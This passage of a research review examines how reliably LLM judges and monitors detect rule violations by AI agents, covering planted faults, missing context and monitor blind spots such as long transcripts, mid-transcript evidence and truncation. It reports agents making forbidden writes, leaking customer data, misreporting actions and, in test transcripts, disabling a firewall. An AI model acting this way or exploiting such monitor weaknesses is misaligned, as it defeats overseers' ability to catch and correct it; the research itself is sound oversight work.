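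The check also requires knowing in advance whether a write is correct. A benchmark's answer key provides this, but a live service has no answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify, for each type of request, whether the agent should make a write. This would work for requests that the rules always allow or always forbid. But the airline allows cancellations only under certain conditions, so the company would need a program that tests whether those conditions are met.

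*The Agent Knew* (2026) introduces more detailed checks for the same airline benchmark. It labels each write as allowed or not allowed, based on the rule document and the state of the database. It found that 227 of 894 writes by four agents (25%) were not allowed.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares the name and arguments of each write with those in the answer key, which would catch the cancellation of the wrong booking. This comparison ignores the order of the writes, which sometimes matters. In one task, the reference solution upgrades a basic economy ticket and then changes its flights. An agent tried to change the flights first. That call was in the answer key, but a separate program that enforced the rules blocked it because the ticket was still basic economy. The enforcing program was also incomplete, as it lacked the rule that customers can't pay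 for flight changes with a travel certificate.

According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), such programs cannot check rules about the meaning of free text, so a person or a judge would still have to decide whether the airline agent had made a "subjective recommendation".

A program may work as well as a judge when it can express the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written rules into a program that checks each database change before the agent makes it. The study compared this program with a language model that read the dialogue and checked the same kind of change. In one setup, agents completed about as many tasks with either check, although the language model's checks took 347 calls over 250 runs and the program's took none. When the researchers used a locally run model instead, agents succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32%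 with the program.

### When the program and the judge apply different standards

Elkoussy and Perez compared a judge with a program that tests whether an agent's answer is grounded, that is, based on what the agent read. They asked agents to find functions and classes in public Python projects, and collected 1,917 runs on 160 questions. The program extracted the file paths, function names and other identifiers from each answer, and checked whether each appeared in material from a file the agent had opened. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the question, the tool calls and the answer, and assessed whether the tool results supported every claim. It judged each run five times, and the researchers combined the votes.

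The judge and the program agreed on 77.6% of runs, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, since the program classified only 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge only 6.4%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez's figures don't support their conclusion that the judge treated the program's test as necessary but not sufficient. For agreement to be 77.6%, the judge and the program can have both called only about 2.5% of answers grounded. The judge must therefore have accepted about another 4% that the program rejected, which is more than half of all the answers the judge accepted.

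The judge and the program applied different standards. The judge's prompt allowed identifiers from any tool result, while the program ignored directory listings. An agent that saw a file name in a listing and gave it as the answer without opening the file could therefore pass the judge's check but fail the program's.

The program also passed some answers that the judge might have failed. It passed refusals because they contained no identifiers to check. When a strict prompt told agents to refuse if they lacked evidence, 92% of the Qwen3.5-397B answers that the program labeled grounded were refusals. The program could also pass an answer that named the wrong file, as long as the agent had opened that file.

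The low kappa shows that developers can't substitute one evaluator for the other, but there were no human labels to show which was more accurate. Elkoussy and Perez also trained an agent using a program's scores, but those scores came from checks on procedure.

### Judging with and without the correct answer

A judge of a live agent usually has no answer key. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference an answer key makes. They tested judges on whether a planned sequence of tool calls was correct, not on whether an agent had followed written rules.

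The researchers generated 3,808 business requests, each with a set of available tools and a correct plan. They wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request, with the harder ones worded more ambiguously. Five models wrote plans for them, and a program compared each plan with the correct one on four points: the choice of tools, the argument names, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covered. Six judges marked the same plans on the same points, once with the correct plan in the prompt and once without it.

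A judge's score is 100% minus the average gap between its marks and the program's. The table averages the results over the five models that wrote the plans. The last row shows the score an evaluator would get by giving every plan full marks.

| Judge | Easy, with correct plan | Easy, without | Hard, with correct plan | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
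| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Full marks for every plan | 88.9 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

Judges of all sizes scored almost the same on hard requests when they weren't given the correct plan. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling of 77 to 82% and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task. But the best judge scored only about four points higher than the evaluator that gives everything full marks, so a score of nearly 80% is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a bad plan. The prompt also made full marks the default when the judge had no correct plan, which probably made the judges' scores more alike.

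Seeing the correct plan helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but it lowered Gemini's score by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5 across all difficulty levels. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges relied too heavily on the reference. They tested this by replacing the correct plan with one from an unrelated request. With the unrelated plan, Gemini scored within two points of its result with the correct one, while QwQ-32B scored about the same as it did with no plan.

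Gemini's result is odd, because a judge that closely followed an irrelevant plan should have marked nearly every good answer as wrong and scored very poorly. It seems more likely that having any reference in the prompt, even an irrelevant one, changed how Gemini marked answers.

The program was sometimes too strict. In one example, the correct plan ran two independent checks on a purchase and then combined their results. A model ran the two checks in the opposite order, which made no difference, but the program gave it only a third of the marks for order. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave the model full marks and lost points for disagreeing with the program.

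Human annotators, one per request, reviewed the program's marks on 120 hard requests. They agreed with 92.7% of the marks overall but only 82.5% of those for arguments, mostly because the program penalised extra arguments that the tools would accept. All six judges agreed with the program more closely than with the annotators. On these requests, QwQ-32B ranked first among the judges for agreement with the program but third for agreement with the annotators.

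### Missing information and poor judgement

A judge can give a wrong verdict because it lacks a necessary fact or because it misuses the facts it has. Researchers can often tell which by changing one thing at a time. If the same judge does better with a fuller record of the run, it was missing information. The judge was using its information poorly if another model does better with the original record.

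Im's tests suggest that poor judgement was a large part of GPT-4.1 mini's problem. Adding the rules and the full transcript hardly changed its verdicts. Given the same full transcripts and no rules, Sol caught 34 of the 53 wrong write decisions, while GPT-4.1 mini caught six.

Im's safeguards used GPT-4.1 mini to check each proposed write, and the strictest version could block it, but they had a problem with missing information. Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of runs, nearly all in the airline tasks. The safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, and in some retail runs they stopped legitimate ones.

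In one such run, the checker repeatedly reported that nothing confirmed an order was still pending. The order's status was 950 characters into a tool result, but the checker received only the first 800. In another run, the checker rejected a request on the grounds that the customer had not proved their identity. The customer had proved it in earlier messages, which the software had dropped to save space. Im did not measure how many wrong rejections resulted from missing text.

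In both runs, the missing fact was in the transcript, so showing the checker more of it could have helped. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) contains violations by business agents that depend on what happened earlier in a workflow. An auditor that saw only the final action detected 9% of them, compared with 96% when it had the relevant information from earlier steps.

Even the full transcript sometimes lacks the information a judge needs to detect a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a file called "Team Reference Sheet", which only HR and management may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool results show this restriction, so no judge could reliably detect the violation from the transcript alone.

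Wu and Gong built a benchmark, PhantomPolicy, with 60 cases of this general kind and 60 safe ones. The deciding fact might be that a document is confidential, that a contact has left the company or that an email thread is part of a legal dispute. Five models each acted as the agent in all 120 cases. People reviewed all 600 runs and found violations in 304.

The study tested a simple filter that looked for visible clues, such as salary terms and sums of money, and a program called Sentinel that could also consult the hidden company records. It did not test a language-model judge. The filter caught 40% of the violations, so some transcripts contained clues. Sentinel caught 88% and raised only five false flags. A good judge might catch more than the filter, but it could not reliably catch violations when the transcript lacks the deciding fact.

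Even with access to the facts, Sentinel sometimes reached the wrong verdict. Its rules did not cover every situation. Wu and Gong counted 37 misses, including 10 in which Sentinel asked for clarification instead of blocking the action.

Written rules can at least help the agent, even when these facts are missing. When Wu and Gong gave agents general company rules, without saying which files or people the rules applied to, the violation rate in the risky cases fell from 95% to 41%. The agents may have made better use of visible clues, or they may have become more cautious. The study doesn't report how often they refused safe requests, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

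The practical remedy is to give a judge access to the relevant company records, which have to be fairly complete. In a separate test, Wu and Gong randomly removed people, documents and other entries from Sentinel's records. With half of the entries gone, Sentinel's recall fell from 100% to an average of 52%.

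## Tests with planted violations

Human labels and exact checks can both be wrong about whether an agent broke a rule. Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a violation in a compliant run. They check that the rest of the run still makes sense, and the judge grades the original and altered runs separately. Software engineers have long assessed a program's tests the same way, by making small deliberate errors in the program and counting how many the tests catch.

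In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, for example, the written procedure tells the agent to identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. If the customer is eligible, the agent must refund exactly the authorised amount. Otherwise, it must escalate the case. In both cases, it must then reply. A script performs these steps correctly. To plant a fault, a program changes one step in the script's list of tool calls and runs the new list, so every tool result in the faulty run comes from the simulated desk. The refund tool does not check eligibility, so the refund still goes through if the program deletes the eligibility step.

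The test set contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of these faults:

| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Leaves the right refund or escalation? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Always |
| Reads the policy for an invented product | No | Always |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | Only for full-price refunds |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | Never |
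| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | Never |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | Always |

An edit can leave traces that a real fault would not. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds too much but its reply, copied from the clean run, still states the authorised amount. The mismatch gives an extra clue to a judge that reads the steps. Judges might also react to any edit, harmful or not. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tested for this using 60 runs with only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and found that the edits made little difference.

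### Recall without detection

One of Mohammadi's judges, Qwen2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean run and it could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with each of these faults.

The judge was simply flagging many replies, including 33 of the 100 clean ones, even though its prompt said that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a fault. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full-price refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent escalated because the order was too old, could not be refunded or belonged to someone else. Its recall on wrong refund amounts was high because that fault can occur only in runs with a refund, and the judge flagged most of those whether or not the amount was wrong.

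Paired discrimination removes this effect. It is the judge's flag rate on faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean runs they came from. For a set of pairs, this equals

(pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the clean run) / all pairs.

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no clean run, and about 0 if it flags everything or flags at random.

Recall and paired discrimination differ greatly for faults where the case still ended in the right refund or escalation. The judge flagged 79 of these 175 faults, a recall of 45%. It also graded the clean version for 167 of them. In 117 of those pairs, the two replies were identical, and the judge always gave both versions the same verdict. In the other 50 pairs, the faulty reply contained an invented promise. The judge flagged 25 of the faulty versions but also 17 of the clean ones. It flagged only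 the faulty version in 10 pairs and only the clean version in two. Across all 167 pairs, planting a fault therefore raised the flag rate by 4.8 percentage points, a paired discrimination of (10 − 2) / 167, or +0.048.

Recall can also change without any change in the judge's ability to detect faults. Mohammadi later reran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the model-serving software. Recall on the four undetectable faults fell to 20–26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

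A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received every step and had a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs. Its yes-or-no verdicts were therefore useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones, with a paired discrimination of −0.01. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged.

### Judges that see the whole run

Qwen2.5 14B did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

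The same judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The program used four different sentences for these. The judge caught the one offering a voucher in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. One reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the record mentioned. The judge checked the six steps, found them all correct and passed the run.

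Mohammadi had changed both what the judge saw and what it was asked to do, so he also tested the two changes separately. When the judge saw every step but was told to grade only the reply, it caught all 100 refunds made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount. But it caught only 32 of the 50 lookups of an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. The judge needed to see the steps to catch any of these faults, but it reliably reported the less consequential ones only when told to check each step.

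The clinical study found a similar pattern with six judge models and 416 planted faults, mostly in runs by real agents. When the judges saw only the request and final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs, and their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full trajectory, their paired discrimination was 0.75 across all faults. They scored highest, from 0.83 to 0.93, on wrong patients, doses, units and medical codes, and lowest, at 0.45, when the agent misreported a value from the patient's record.

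In some of these misses, the judge detected the fault but accepted it. Of 40 reviewed verdicts that passed a run, nine came with explanations stating that the reported value contradicted the record. Mohammadi's judge missed 41 invented promises, but it mentioned at least 11 of them in its explanations and accepted them. A clearer instruction about what counts as a violation might help in such cases, but not when the judge overlooks the fault.

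Larger models also make mistakes in both directions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to carry out harmful tasks. A language model rewrote the agent's messages in 16 transcripts to violate the scoring criteria and corrected another 16 to meet them. Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 violating transcripts, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered.

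| Judge | Violations caught, of 16 | Corrected transcripts passed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |

Opus missed five violations, and Gemini wrongly flagged four corrected transcripts. The samples are too small to support Dev and colleagues' description of these as opposite weaknesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's recall runs from 41% to 89%, which includes the 87.5% that the other three judges achieved. The criteria also came from a benchmark of harmful tasks, so the results may not apply to rules such as an airline's.

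### Noticing a breach and naming the rule

Experimenters can also make the agent commit the violation. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents an altered copy of their guidelines, then had judges grade the dialogues against the original. In each dialogue, they replaced 30% of the guidelines for the customer's task with incompatible versions. Half the time, they also replaced a guideline that applies only under certain conditions. Following an incompatible version must break the original guideline. Changing "at most three options" to "only two" would not work, because offering two options complies with both.

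Altering an agent's inputs does not guarantee that it will misbehave. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), some agents given wrong tool results worked out the right value from context, or noticed the problem and transferred the customer to a person. Yang and colleagues therefore used several language models to check that each reply followed the altered guideline, and regenerated any that did not. A human reviewer agreed with this check on 95 of 100 replies.

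The labels are less certain than those in Mohammadi's support-desk test, partly because Yang and colleagues wanted difficult cases. They kept an altered guideline only if a language-model judge missed the violation it caused. But a judge also reports no violation when there is none, so this filter could have let in replies that broke no rule. A human reviewer disagreed with that judge on 16 of 100 cases, and Yang and colleagues don't report the direction of the disagreements. Most of the planted violations are probably real, since Gemini 3 Pro later flagged about 94% of them while wrongly flagging few compliant turns.

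Some labels are still debatable. One guideline tells the agent to transfer certain claims for damaged wheelchairs "to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent began taking the claim itself. GPT-5 accepted this as a claims workflow, and the benchmark counts that verdict as an error.

The finished benchmark has 318 airline, healthcare and insurance dialogues, with an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. For every turn, the judge has to name the guideline that applies and say whether the agent broke it. These are some of the scores, averaged over the three industries:

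| Judge | Compliant turns: right rule and verdict | Violating turns flagged | Whole dialogues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 94% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 87% | 85% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 54% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 29% | 2% |

The third column counts any flag on a violating turn, even if the judge names the wrong guideline. The last column counts only dialogues in which the judge names the right guideline and gives the right verdict on every turn, which is hard in a long dialogue. A judge that is right on 95% of turns, with independent errors, would get every turn right in only about 42% of 17-turn dialogues.

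A judge sometimes names the wrong guideline but still reaches the right verdict. In one dialogue, the agent transferred the customer to a person and then said a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly found no violation in the goodbye, but its answer was scored as wrong because it applied the guideline on transfers instead of the one on ending calls.

The same confusion can also make a judge miss a violation. Yang and colleagues reviewed 256 violations that GPT-5 missed and attributed 180 of the misses to this confusion. The agent's forbidden behaviour resembled a different stage of the procedure, so GPT-5 applied that stage's rule and judged the turn compliant. GPT-5 also flagged fewer violations than a much smaller judge that Yang and colleagues had trained on similar dialogues. A judge that checks one named rule at a time, as in many of the studies above, avoids this confusion because it doesn't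 have to find the right rule first.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A reviewer who receives a flagged transcript also needs to know where to look. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can locate mistakes in runs where nobody attacks or misleads the agent. Its 596 trajectories average 24 steps. In 400 of them, language models planted one to three mistakes that could cause serious harm. For example, one agent cancels a meeting after the user has withdrawn the request, and another reports that it sent an email when sending had failed. Another 136 are safe runs made in the same way, and the remaining 60 reconstruct real cases.

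The mistakes fall into five categories, only some of which resemble rule violations. The closest are skipping a required check and doing something the user did not authorise. Three annotators reviewed each candidate run, and Wang and colleagues kept only the runs that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases that a judge would face in practice.

The table gives results for the planted runs. The first score is balanced accuracy at telling risky runs from safe ones. The others measure how well judges find the faulty steps, using F1, which combines precision and recall.

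| Judge | Risky or safe | Step | Step and category (of 5) | Step and subtype (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 92 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 56 | 44 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 57 | 45 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 59 | 46 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 56 | 44 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 29 | 14 | 11 |

The strongest models come within 10 points of people at recognising a risky run, but are about 30 points behind at finding the planted step. The scoring is generous, since a judge gets credit for any step within three of the planted one. In a 24-step run, that usually covers seven steps, so a random guess would often succeed.

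The last two columns probably make the models look worse than they are. When a step fitted several categories, the annotators used a fixed order of precedence to choose one. The human evaluators had trained on these guidelines, but the judges' prompts did not include the full order. A judge could therefore find the right step, describe the problem reasonably and still be marked wrong.

Wang and colleagues also cut each risky run just after its first planted mistake, to simulate monitoring an agent while it works. GPT-5.5 flagged 86% of the complete risky runs but only 45% of the shortened ones. Later steps may make an early mistake easier to see, but some complete runs also contain a second or third mistake, which gives the judge more chances to flag them.

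### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers can plant violations to find out which kinds a judge misses and what information it needs to catch them. They can also test a rare but serious violation without waiting for an agent to commit it. But the judge's overall recall depends partly on how many violations of each kind the researchers choose to plant.

Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk itself in 60 cases. His rule-checking program found faults in 13, and in all of them the agent had stopped before refunding or escalating. The program could not detect two of the six kinds of planted fault, so the cases may have contained other faults. Judging with every step in view, the same model flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted faults of this kind in the same series of tests.

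Knowing how common each kind of fault was would not have corrected the estimate, because the natural early stops were much harder to spot than the planted ones. The judge's 88% recall on planted early stops predicts that it would catch 11 or 12 of the 13 natural ones, but it missed seven. In the planted runs, the agent ended by saying that it was looking into the matter and would get back to the customer. In the seven natural runs that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and gave an answer that sounded like a resolution.

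Other comparisons also suggest that planted faults differ from natural ones. The clinical study planted eight kinds of error. A program then checked 587 unmodified runs that had passed the benchmark and flagged nine. In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but had skipped the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the cause of failures in data systems, compared planted faults with ten real incidents. Three models ranked in the same order on both, but none of the real faults came from the same families as the planted ones.

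False-alarm rates from the planted runs may not hold for other cases either. Wang and colleagues based their 60 reconstructed cases, half of them risky, on audits of office agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each caught 26 of the 30 risky cases. Sonnet wrongly flagged 15 of the 30 safe ones, or 50%, compared with 24% of the safe runs in the main test. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged nine, or 30%, compared with 40% in the main test. Sonnet therefore looked better than GPT-5.5 on the planted runs but worse on the reconstructed cases, although 60 cases are too few to rank them with confidence.

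Software testing researchers have studied this question for longer, and their evidence is mixed. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which carefully selected artificial faults were a good indicator of how well a program's tests would catch real ones. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study by Papadakis and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between catching artificial faults and catching real ones after accounting for the number of tests.

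Precision in real use also depends on how common violations are, which a planted test does not measure. For the strongest judge in the clinical study, 63% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were. To find out which figure is closer for a deployed agent, someone has to label a random sample of its runs, including those the judge passed.

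## The effects of transcript length, position and order

A judge that catches a violation in a short transcript may miss the same violation in a long one. It may also change its verdict when the evidence appears at a different place in the transcript, or when the researcher reverses the order of two runs the judge is comparing. There are four separate effects, and each needs its own test, although people often group them as "long-context" failures or "position bias".

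| Effect | Judge that checks one run against a rule | Judge that compares two runs | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length effect: more text to search | Affected | Affected | Add harmless steps around the same violation |
| Position effect: evidence early, in the middle or late | Affected | Affected | Move the same violation |
| Length preference: favouring longer runs | Affected mainly if it gives a graded score | Affected | Pad one run with useless steps |
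| Order effect: favouring the run in one position | Not affected | Affected | Swap the two runs |

### More text around the same violation

*Classifier Context Rot*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, isolated the effect of length in transcripts of coding agents by keeping the violation the same and changing only the amount of harmless text around it. In one test, the researchers put 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work before the point where an agent maliciously disables a firewall. In another, they added an obvious attack, such as sending the user's data to an outside address, to one command in a clean transcript.

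The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompt listed categories of harmful behaviour but included no rule document. With the extra text in front, they missed the dangerous actions in the firewall test 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios don't give the miss rates themselves, since a thirtyfold increase could be from 1% to 30% or from 3% to 90%. All three judges also missed some of the obvious attacks in long transcripts.

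The researchers had adjusted the prompts so that each judge flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. Even if the judges raised no false flags on long transcripts, that would offset at most two points of the lost recall, so the judges had become worse at telling bad runs from good ones.

Long transcripts can also make a judge too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used an agent that reads a user's emails to work out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They planted violations at the beginning, middle or end of its runs and added unrelated email and file searches. The transcripts fell into six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each run with a violation had a counterpart without one, and the judge rated how suspicious each was from 1 to 5.

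With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the gap between the average scores of violating and clean runs shrank to almost nothing in the longest transcripts. Above 30,000 tokens, clean runs could receive higher scores than violating ones. The decline was steepest when the violation was paying a misspelled address or splitting a large forbidden payment into smaller ones.

In the test closest to a written rule, the user tells the agent to pay only for the resort, and the agent makes a $500 payment from the dining funds. Sonnet was poor at telling these runs from their clean counterparts at every length, so length can't be the main cause, though the prompt may be. Under the prompt's criteria, actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, and accessing information became suspicious only if the agent shared it externally or used it for some other nefarious purpose. The prompt also included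 the question of whether the agent had followed its instructions. A judge that gave more weight to the criteria than to that question could reasonably give the dining payment a low score.

The comparison between length ranges also does not isolate the effect of length. In the longest runs with split payments, added material makes up only about 6% of the text, so most of the extra length must come from the original runs, which may differ in other ways.

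The effect of length depends on the model, and short tests may not reveal it. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested whether judges could tell when an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. If a user asks for their delivery address, for example, either customer's address would look plausible in the reply, so a single transcript contains no evidence of a leak. Xu therefore gave some judges a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. If the stated address differs between them, the assistant has leaked data.

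Xu then varied the length from 2 to 64 turns, with the stated value always in the middle. Judges that saw only one run averaged about 50% balanced accuracy at every length, as expected. Of the seven judges that saw both runs and the rule, five did about as well on long sessions as on short ones, or improved by up to nine points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points as sessions grew longer and ended barely above chance. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop. No individual model declined smoothly with length, although the average over all seven did.

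These judges had to compare one value in two transcripts, a much narrower task than checking a run against an airline's rules, and the models are fairly old. But if length can ruin a judge's performance on such a simple task, developers should test a judge on transcripts as long as the ones it will check in use.

### Long runs are often harder runs

Comparing scores on naturally long and short runs is easier than padding transcripts, but the results are harder to interpret. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong, then had judges label the same steps. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, the share of steps the judges labelled correctly was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower, and the share of runs in which they identified the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower.

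Length may not be the reason judges do worse on long transcripts. Harder tasks take more steps, and failing agents often keep trying. On one set of research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. The longest runs therefore probably contain more mistakes and more difficult decisions, which might make them hard to judge at any length.

The scoring may also explain why accuracy at finding the first error fell more than step accuracy. A longer run gives the judge more steps to choose from. If a run contains no error, the judge only has to report none, and such runs are probably less common among the longest. Late detection lowers step accuracy less because, once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on it is labeled wrong until the agent recovers. A judge that notices the mistake two steps late can still label most of the later steps correctly.

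Gemini 3 Flash lost much of its accuracy on the long runs when it answered without extended reasoning, but its accuracy stayed fairly stable when it used extended reasoning. This result doesn't show whether length or difficulty caused the drop either, since reasoning could help with both.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a steeper decline among judges that choose the better of two runs. Accuracy was fairly steady below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell faster for judges that read both runs together than for models that scored each run separately, probably because the judges had twice as much to read. But the longest single run in this benchmark has fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the average in every category is below 7,000. Very few of the 1,171 pairs can therefore exceed 32,000 tokens, so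 the scores below chance could easily be noise.

### Early, middle and late evidence

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested when this happens. They placed a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked true-or-false questions about the passage. One sentence was enough to answer some questions, while others required combining facts.

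Veseli and colleagues measured input length as a share of the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The drop in performance on relevant text in the middle was largest when the input filled up to half the window. In longer inputs, the advantage of early passages faded until models did no better on them than on middle ones, and sometimes worse. Late passages kept most of their advantage, so in a nearly full window models did best when the relevant text was close to the end.

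A coding transcript of 49,000 tokens fills 38% of a 128,000-token window but about 5% of a million-token one, so a judge with a larger window might show a different position effect on the same transcript. But these experiments tested retrieval and reasoning, not judging. The model could tell from the question what to look for in the passage, while a judge may have to notice a violation that nobody has pointed out.

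*Classifier Context Rot* placed an obvious attack at different points in a long transcript and found that judges were most likely to miss it in the middle, especially if they answered without extended reasoning. In the firewall test, detection by a judge without extended reasoning fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens came before the attack and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

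That attack comes about five-sixths of the way through the transcript, so a violation can be hard to find even when it comes late. The amount of text after a violation may matter as much as its distance from the beginning. Judges could identify the obvious attacks when the transcript stopped immediately after them, which supports this explanation. Each attack occupied a short stretch of text, so the study did not test violations that a judge has to piece together from distant steps, which could be harder still to detect.

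A test of position also has to record which step the detector flagged, because a flag may be unrelated to the violation. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that turn harmful at a known step in runs averaging about 13 steps. A detector that matched the agent's actions against 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs. But the first flag came at the harmful step or within three steps after it in only 23% of the flagged runs. More than three-quarters of the detector's alerts came earlier, while the agent was still behaving properly.

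A language-model judge that raises false flags could mislead researchers in the same way as that detector, which was not a language model. A later violation has more harmless steps before it, and each gives the judge another chance to flag the run for the wrong reason. The judge's recall could therefore seem higher for late violations even if it was no better at finding them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues examined the errors of judges that compared runs and found that the judges often excused a violation at the end of a run if many harmless, successful turns came before it. They don't give a rate. This leniency could matter for customer-service agents, since Fan and colleagues found that the first errors in τ²-bench runs tended to come late, often when the agent broke a rule or misunderstood a new request.

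### When the deciding text is cut

Shortening a long transcript can remove evidence the judge needs to tell whether the agent broke a rule. Suppose a hotel's agent needs a manager's approval to refund more than $200. In a run of 40 steps, it asks for approval at step 15 and refunds $250 at step 38, but the software sends the judge only the first ten steps and the last ten. The judge sees the refund but not the manager's answer, and those 20 steps could be the same whether the manager approved or refused. The judge may therefore wrongly flag a refund that the manager approved.

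Errors caused by cutting transcripts can look like an effect of length, because the software cuts only long ones. Anyone testing the effect of length therefore has to confirm that the judge received the whole transcript.

A warning that the software has cut some of the text is only a rough guide to whether the deciding text is missing. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested such a warning on a model that makes decisions about documents. The warning necessarily appeared in every case where the deciding text was missing, but in two-thirds of the cases with a warning, the deciding text was still there. The test's design determined that proportion, so it could be quite different for agent transcripts.

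Truncating transcripts does not explain every error on long ones. When Im removed the length limits, GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8 of its 120 verdicts without the rule document and 5 with it.

### Preferring the longer run

A judge that compares two runs may prefer the longer one because it looks more thorough. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a test in which the experimenter copies a correct run and adds redundant, repeated steps to the end. The padded copy is worse by design, so a judge that chooses it is probably rewarding length.

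KC defines this test for agent runs but reports results only for text answers, using one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In small samples, the judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on 419 pairs of short answers. They measured the judges' bias towards answers padded with a generic, harmless passage. The bias was much smaller in stronger models, falling from 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, to about 13% for several versions of the larger model MiniMax.

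Some evidence suggests that judges show a similar preference when they assess agents. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that when the available tools were irrelevant to the task, judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over those that simply answered. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to add useless calls.

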